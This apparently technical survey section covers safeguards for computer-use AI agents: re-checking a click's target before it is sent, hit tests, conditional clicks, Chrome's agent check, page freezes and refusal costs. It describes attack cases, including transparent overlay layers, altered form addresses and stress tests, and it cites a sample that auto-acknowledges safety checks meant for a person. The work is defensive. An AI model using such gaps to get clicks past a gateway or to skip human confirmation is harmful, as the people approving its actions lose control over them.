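In these tests, the agent chose again from a new screenshot after each stop. This takes as long as the first choice, so the screen may change again. Chen and Wang measured this effect with a game in which Qwen3.8-27B had to click a moving balloon. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the original click hit it in all 100 trials, but when a program detected the movement and restarted the model, all 100 clicks missed because the balloon had moved further by then. If the balloon jumped once and stayed still, restarting worked in 99 trials.

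Correcting the coordinates of the pending click worked much better. In a test that resembles the mail example, a banner moves a button two seconds after the page appears. The original click always missed the button, and the corrected click always hit it. But Chen and Wang wrote the correction rules specifically for each task. A gateway would also have to check the corrected click as a new action, as with Playwright's automatic retry.

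### A small model that watches the screen

NightWatch, a rival method by Su and colleagues, is designed to ignore harmless changes. A small vision model examines the screen while the agent's model is reasoning and again before the click. It answers fixed questions, such as whether the target is still in the same place and whether a new dialog covers it. An ordinary program then compares the answers with fixed thresholds and can interrupt the agent's model, discard the click, or let it through.

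On the 49 web tasks, MiMo-V2.6-Flash succeeded 44.2% of the time with NightWatch and 39.5% without any re-check. On the dashboards, it reached 81.5%. The check before the click takes about a quarter of a second. When Su and colleagues switched off only this check, the share of actions whose target area had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%.

NightWatch is designed to help agents complete more tasks, and it wasn't tested against attacks. It discards at most two clicks per step, so a page that keeps changing can't hold up the agent forever. For a purchase or a deletion, a gateway would need the opposite rule and refuse the click if the screen still hasn't settled. Because NightWatch examines only pixels, it is no better than Xu's re-check at detecting a transparent layer.

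### The time a re-check takes

A re-check that compares pictures takes time because it needs a screenshot. Xu reports that the whole procedure takes less than 0.1 seconds, including about 0.05 seconds for the screenshot. But in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test of software for running agents, requesting a screenshot in OSWorld alone took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Su and colleagues report 1.4 seconds per checked click for their version of Xu's re-check, including the window list.

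The screenshot comes before the comparisons, so a change during them goes undetected. Chen and Wang call an action *stale* if a newer observation was available before the agent committed to the action, and *invalidated* if the screen changed after the agent committed but before the application received the action. A re-check can prevent only stale actions.

Suppose the model takes 6.51 seconds and a window comes to the front at a random moment before the click. If the re-check adds 0.1 seconds, the chance that the window appears after the re-check's screenshot is at most 1.5%. If the re-check adds 1.4 seconds, the chance could be as high as 18%, depending on how early in the re-check the program takes the screenshot. The click also takes time, with 25 milliseconds between pressing and releasing the mouse button in *cua-speedrun*.

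### What a hit test could find

Xu concludes that a gateway needs information from inside the application as well as comparisons of pictures and window lists. Xu didn't evaluate a hit test, so the last two columns of this table are inferences from how the lookups work. These inferences assume that the hit test starts from the screen and continues inside the web page, and that the bounding-box search chooses the smallest element in the page's tree.

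| Change after the screenshot | Xu's re-check | Hit test before the click | Bounding-box search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification in a corner | Stops the click | Finds the right button | Finds the right button |
| Another window over the button | Stops the click | Finds the window | Finds the covered button |
| Transparent layer in the page | Lets it through | Finds the layer | Finds the covered button |
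| New address for the order form | Lets it through | Finds the right button | Finds the right button |

In the third row, the hit test should return the layer, since transparent elements still take clicks. The bounding-box search would choose "Place Order", which is much smaller than the layer. The accessibility tree may not contain the layer, since browsers can leave out empty containers.

A plain container in front isn't proof of an attack, so the gateway should also run a hit test when the agent takes its screenshot. If the first test returns "Place Order" and the later one returns an unnamed container, the gateway should stop the click. A browser extension that can add a layer may also be able to tamper with the functions that page scripts call, so it would be safer to run both hit tests through the browser's debugging protocol.

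The hit test also handles the notification better than the picture comparison does. A notification in the corner changes thousands of pixels, but the element at the click position stays the same, so the gateway can let the click through. On a busy screen, the gateway could just repeat the lookup when the picture changes.

In the last row, an attacker with access to the page changes only the address the order form is sent to. The real button is still in front, so a hit test passes. To catch this, the gateway would have to read the form's address at both moments and compare the two. Xu suggests a fourth test that compares the structure of the page before and after, but hasn't built it. On a live page, this test would have to ignore the many harmless changes that also set off the monitor by Jiang and colleagues.

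## Clicking only if the approved element is still there

The re-checks described so far use one command to read the interface and another to click, so the interface can always change in between. Jiang and colleagues propose that an agent submit each click with a *precondition*, a condition the page must meet, and that the browser test it and click in a single step. If the test failed, the browser would return an error explaining why, and the agent would look at the page again and choose a new action.

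They suggest three kinds of precondition: the target element's identity, its bounding box, or a digest of its relevant attributes. A *digest* is a short code calculated from some data, which in practice changes whenever the data do. None of these is enough alone. The identity stays the same when a list reuses a row for another message, and the box stays the same when the price next to the button rises. A digest of the price doesn't change when the button moves and something else takes its place. All three can also hold while a dialog covers the button, so the browser should test whether the element would receive the click.

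### The procedure in six steps

Jiang and colleagues write that web platforms don't yet offer such a click to outside programs. A gateway can approximate it:

1. **Resolve.** The gateway finds the frontmost window at the click's coordinates and does a hit test inside it, down to the nearest control.
2. **Record.** It stores the element, the app or website, the control's role and name, the message or product the control belongs to, and any values that matter, such as a price.
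3. **Judge.** It applies its rules to this record. If it has to ask a person, it shows them the record as well as the agent's description of the click.
4. **Resolve again.** Once it has an answer, it repeats the hit test at the same coordinates and rereads the values.
5. **Compare.** It compares each stored item with the new reading. Some items have to be equal, while others only have to stay within a limit.
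6. **Send or refuse.** If everything matches, it sends the click at once and cancels the approval, so that nobody can use it twice. Otherwise it refuses and tells the agent which item changed.

The gateway takes both readings after the agent's screenshot, so they match if the banner in the mail example loads between the screenshot and step 1. It therefore also has to compare the first record with the agent's stated intent, or with a copy of the accessibility tree saved with the screenshot.

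### A purchase that waits two minutes

Suppose an agent buying headphones takes a screenshot at 0:00 and then clicks "Buy now" at (980, 610). The gateway makes its record at 0:06. The rules require a person's approval for purchases, and the person answers at 2:06.

| Stored item | At 0:06 | At 2:06 | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | The shop | The shop | Equal | Pass |
| Control | Button "Buy now" | Button "Buy now" | Equal | Pass |
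| Product number | 4471 | 4471 | Equal | Pass |
| Quantity | 1 | 1 | Equal | Pass |
| Total price | $89 | $94 | No higher than approved | Fail |
| Visitors viewing the item | 12 | 31 | Ignore | – |

The gateway refuses the click because the person approved $89. It shows them the new price, $94, and since they are still at the screen, they accept it within five seconds. The gateway reads the page a third time, finds $94 again and sends the click. If the person had approved "up to $95" at the start, the first comparison would have passed.

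The gateway doesn't need to ask the person again if the approved element has only moved. If a banner had pushed "Buy now" down by 60 pixels, the gateway would have refused the click at (980, 610), and the agent would have chosen new coordinates. The approval would still apply as long as the new record matched the approved one in everything but position.

A short gap remains between steps 4 and 6. On a web page, the gateway can shorten it by making the comparison in an event listener as the browser delivers the click. Playwright does this, but checks only the element. The gateway's listener would also read the product number, quantity and price, and cancel the click if any had changed. It should check on the mouse press and again on the click event, because many buttons act only on the click event. This comes close to the conditional click of Jiang and colleagues, though a hostile page may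 be able to interfere with the listener.

### The check in Chrome's own agent

The code for Chrome's own agent includes something close to a conditional click. According to a comment in Chromium's *tool.h*, just before an action the browser checks that the live page still matches what the agent could see at its last observation. The comment was in version 139, from 2025, before Jiang and colleagues published their proposal.

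For a coordinate click, the check has three parts:

1. The browser keeps a description of the page from the agent's last observation, as Chromium's code for tabs shows. It looks up which element the description has at the click's coordinates.
2. It finds the frame that is at those coordinates now. If this doesn't match the frame in the description, it refuses the click (Chromium).
3. The page's render process does a live hit test. It reports a mismatch unless the element it finds is the remembered one or lies inside it (Chromium (2025)).

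In the mail example, the description has "Archive" at (440, 315) but the live hit test returns "Delete", so the third part detects the change. The check also covers changes that happen while the model is reasoning, because the check starts from the agent's observation rather than from a later reading by a gateway.

Chromium's developers write that the check is synchronous, so the browser's state cannot change between the check and the action. This is true of the browser process, but the page runs in a separate render process and can change before the command reaches it, so the hit test there is not redundant.

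If a particular setting is off, the render process logs that it found the wrong element but still lets the click go ahead. The click also goes ahead if the agent has made no observation yet, because there is nothing to compare.

The check compares elements, not their text or values, so it would accept a recycled row and let the agent buy the headphones at $94. The remembered element can also be a container for the one the hit test finds. If the description treats a whole toolbar as one element, a click on any button inside it passes.

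Chrome's agent can also name its target by an ID instead of a coordinate. The render process then calculates a point on the element and tests whether something covers it. If the element is out of view, Chrome can scroll to it first. It doesn't do this for coordinate clicks, because scrolling would make the remembered positions useless.

WebDriver requires a hit test before a click, and Chromium's ChromeDriver implements it. This test is also a precondition, but it is fixed, so a client can't add its own condition, such as a maximum price.

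### Activating the element directly

A gateway can use an element action, which activates the element directly instead of clicking at a position. On Windows, the Invoke method in UI Automation sends a program a request to activate a control, and AXPress is the macOS equivalent. On a web page, a script can call an element's click function. In each case, the same control responds even if it moves between the check and the action.

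This helps only if the gateway has found the right element. If the banner has already moved the menu when the gateway looks up (440, 315), the gateway will find "Delete", and the element action will delete the message.

The more serious drawback, as with Cua's driver, is that an element action can reach an element behind a dialog. If the shop opens a message saying "This item cannot be returned" in front of "Buy now", a scripted click on the button can complete the purchase without anyone answering the message. Playwright's dispatchEvent, which sends scripted events, skips all four checks Playwright makes before an ordinary click.

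Windows offers some protection, because a standard modal dialog disables the window behind it, and Invoke should then fail. But many programs draw their dialogs inside the same window and leave the buttons underneath enabled. A gateway should therefore do a hit test before using an element action, and refuse the action if something unexpected covers the element.

Some programs also ignore element actions or respond to them only partly. A scripted click doesn't produce a mouse press, so a web page that reacts to the press will do nothing. Browsers mark events that come from scripts, and a page can reject them. On the desktop, the program's developers have to implement the action. A reported success doesn't prove that anything happened, as Cua found with the labels inside GTK4 buttons.

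It is better to keep a reference to the element, look up its position at the last moment and then use the mouse. ChromeDriver has done part of this since 2018. *Query the element's position right before dispatching the actions* (Wei, 2018) made it look up the element's position again before each pointer movement, because an earlier action may have changed the layout. The mouse then follows the element if it moves, and a dialog in front of the element still receives the click.

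### Pausing the page or the machine

Jiang and colleagues also propose a *scoped freeze*, in which the browser briefly prevents part of a page from adding or removing elements, changing the layout or inserting an overlay. The rest of the page would keep working.

It matters which part the browser freezes. If it freezes only the elements of the mail menu, a banner above can still push the whole menu down. Freezing the area of the screen where "Archive" receives clicks would prevent this, but the browser would have to hold the banner back or arrange the page around a fixed rectangle. Jiang and colleagues don't say which it should do.

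Chrome's debugging tools have two controls that seem to freeze a page. The first replaces the page's clock with a *virtual* one, which the tool can stop. If a script has scheduled a banner to appear in three seconds, it won't appear while the clock is stopped. But a new price can arrive over the network without any timer, so an operator should test how a stopped clock affects network replies, videos and frames from other sites before relying on it.

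The second control pauses the page's JavaScript in the debugger. Paused scripts can't insert a banner or rewrite a price, but the browser can continue some animations without them, and a frame in another process has to be paused separately. The page also can't respond to a click while its scripts are paused, so the gateway has to resume them first, and waiting tasks may run before the page handles the click.

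If the agent has its own virtual machine, the gateway can pause that instead. This stops every local program, including any that might open a notification or bring a window to the front. Xu considers freezing the operating system the only way to make the check and the click atomic, but rejects it because it would break programs and disturb the user. Disturbing the user is of little concern when only the agent is using the machine.

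But neither kind of pause stops the shop's server. If the gateway paused the machine during the two-minute approval, the new price couldn't reach the page, which would still show $89 when the machine resumed. The comparison would pass, and the shop might charge $94. Connections and one-time passwords can also expire during the pause. Pausing is therefore more useful for the fraction of a second around the final comparison than for the whole approval.

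### Checking the result afterwards

A gateway can also examine what the click did, for example with the model-based comparison that Jiang and colleagues suggest. If the effect doesn't fit the intended action, the agent treats the step as failed and plans again from the current page.

They warn that such a judgment can vary from run to run and that the model may hallucinate. The judgment is also slow. If each one took the 5 to 15 seconds they give for an ordinary reasoning step, 100 clicks would take about 8 to 25 minutes longer.

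An ordinary program can check the agent's work when the expected result is easy to state. In one of OpenAI's samples, the agent writes a note in an editor on a virtual machine, and a program then verifies the text by reading the saved file rather than relying on the agent's account of what it did.

Checking afterwards can't undo a payment or take back a sent email, so the best time to check is just before the irreversible step. For example, after the agent clicks "Add to basket", the gateway can compare the basket with the order before it allows a click on "Pay".

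The gateway also can't always tell whether a click worked. A comment in Chromium's code explains that if the page was already loading another one, the agent may receive a report of success caused by that navigation rather than by its click. In other cases, the click goes through but the reply gets lost. If the gateway gets no reply to a click on "Buy now", it should check the list of orders before trying again, or it may buy two pairs of headphones.

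### What refusals cost

Strict comparison also refuses harmless clicks. If it refuses 2% of them and the refusals are independent, the probability of at least one refusal in 100 clicks is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

On average there will be two refusals. If the agent takes a new screenshot and chooses again after each one, which might take ten seconds, the task takes 20 seconds longer. If each refusal goes to a person who needs two minutes to answer, the task takes four minutes longer, and the person may start approving clicks without reading them.

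To bring the 87% down to 10%, the gateway would have to refuse no more than about 0.1% of harmless clicks. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 3,000 harmless clicks without a refusal, and Xu ran only 30.

An operator can collect this evidence by running the comparison for a while without enforcing it. Chromium's code already counts mismatches even when the setting that refuses mismatched clicks is off. The counts don't show which mismatches were harmless, so someone still has to examine a sample.

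In practice, refusals won't be independent. The same 2% could come entirely from one task in fifty, on a live dashboard where the gateway refuses every click. That task would never finish, even though the other 49 would run without interruption. The average rate is a poor guide to such pages, so the operator should check the rate for each website.

Most clicks don't need the strictest comparison. A reasonable division might be:

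| Click | What has to match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an article, switching tabs | The control at the coordinates | The agent takes a new screenshot |
| Archiving a message, filling a basket | Also the message or product | The agent takes a new screenshot |
| Paying, deleting, sending | Also the app or site and every value in the approval | The gateway asks the person again |

Suppose 5 of the 100 clicks get the strictest comparison, with a refusal rate of 2%, and the other 95 get a looser one with a rate of 0.2%. The probability of at least one refusal falls from 87% to 1 − 0.98⁵ × 0.998⁹⁵, or about 25%. The looser comparison lets more changes get past the gateway, but they affect clicks that the agent can usually reverse.

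The number of attempts also needs a limit. If each attempt fails independently with probability *q*, all three of three attempts fail with probability *q*³. This is 8 in a million when *q* is 2%, but 73% when *q* is 90%. A limit of three therefore makes almost no difference on a quiet page and stops the agent early on a page that never settles. The limit also protects against an attacker, who gets another chance with each attempt. If a single attack succeeds 0.3% of the time, as it did in one of the stress tests by Jiang and colleagues, the chance that at least one of ten attacks succeeds is about 3%.

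Waiting longer rarely helps when a page keeps changing. In Chromium (2025), Chrome's agent waits for the page to become stable after an action before it looks again, and restarts the wait if the page navigates. This works for a page that is still loading, but not for one showing a share price that changes all day. In that case, the gateway can check a limit, such as "no more than $95", instead of requiring an exact match, or compare only the part of the page that affects the decision. If the value has to be exact and changes faster than a person can approve it, the gateway should refuse and have the person make the purchase.

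### What the vendors' tools do today

With the large vendors' tools, the six steps would have to go into the application that carries out the clicks, or into a gateway behind it. Microsoft's guide for its Foundry service describes the same agent loop as the other vendors' guides, in which the next screenshot comes after the action. That screenshot can be used to check the result, but it comes too late to re-check the element before the click.

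OpenAI's tools can leave a longer interval between screenshots. According to Orgo, which provides virtual computers for agents, OpenAI shut down its older preview model on July 23, 2026. Orgo says an application using the current tool carries out all the actions in a list before it sends one new screenshot. A gateway should resolve and record each click in the list separately, just before it happens.

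Google's system can attach a safety decision to an action. The decision may allow the action, block it or require confirmation, and an action without a decision counts as allowed. The decision arrives with the action, so it can't reflect anything that happens on the screen afterwards.

OpenAI's older interface attached a list of pending safety checks to each action, and Microsoft's sample output shows this list as a separate field. One of OpenAI's current samples stops when the model requests a safety check. It also accepts only inputs on a short list and puts the focus back on the editor before every action, so that typed text doesn't go to another window that has taken the focus. Anthropic recommends asking for confirmation before each action in a batch.

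A developer can also switch the question off. In Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a sample from a company that runs cloud browsers, the program acknowledges pending safety checks automatically by default, so a check meant for a person can pass without anyone seeing it. The gateway should therefore hold the click until the person has answered, instead of relying on the agent's program to ask.
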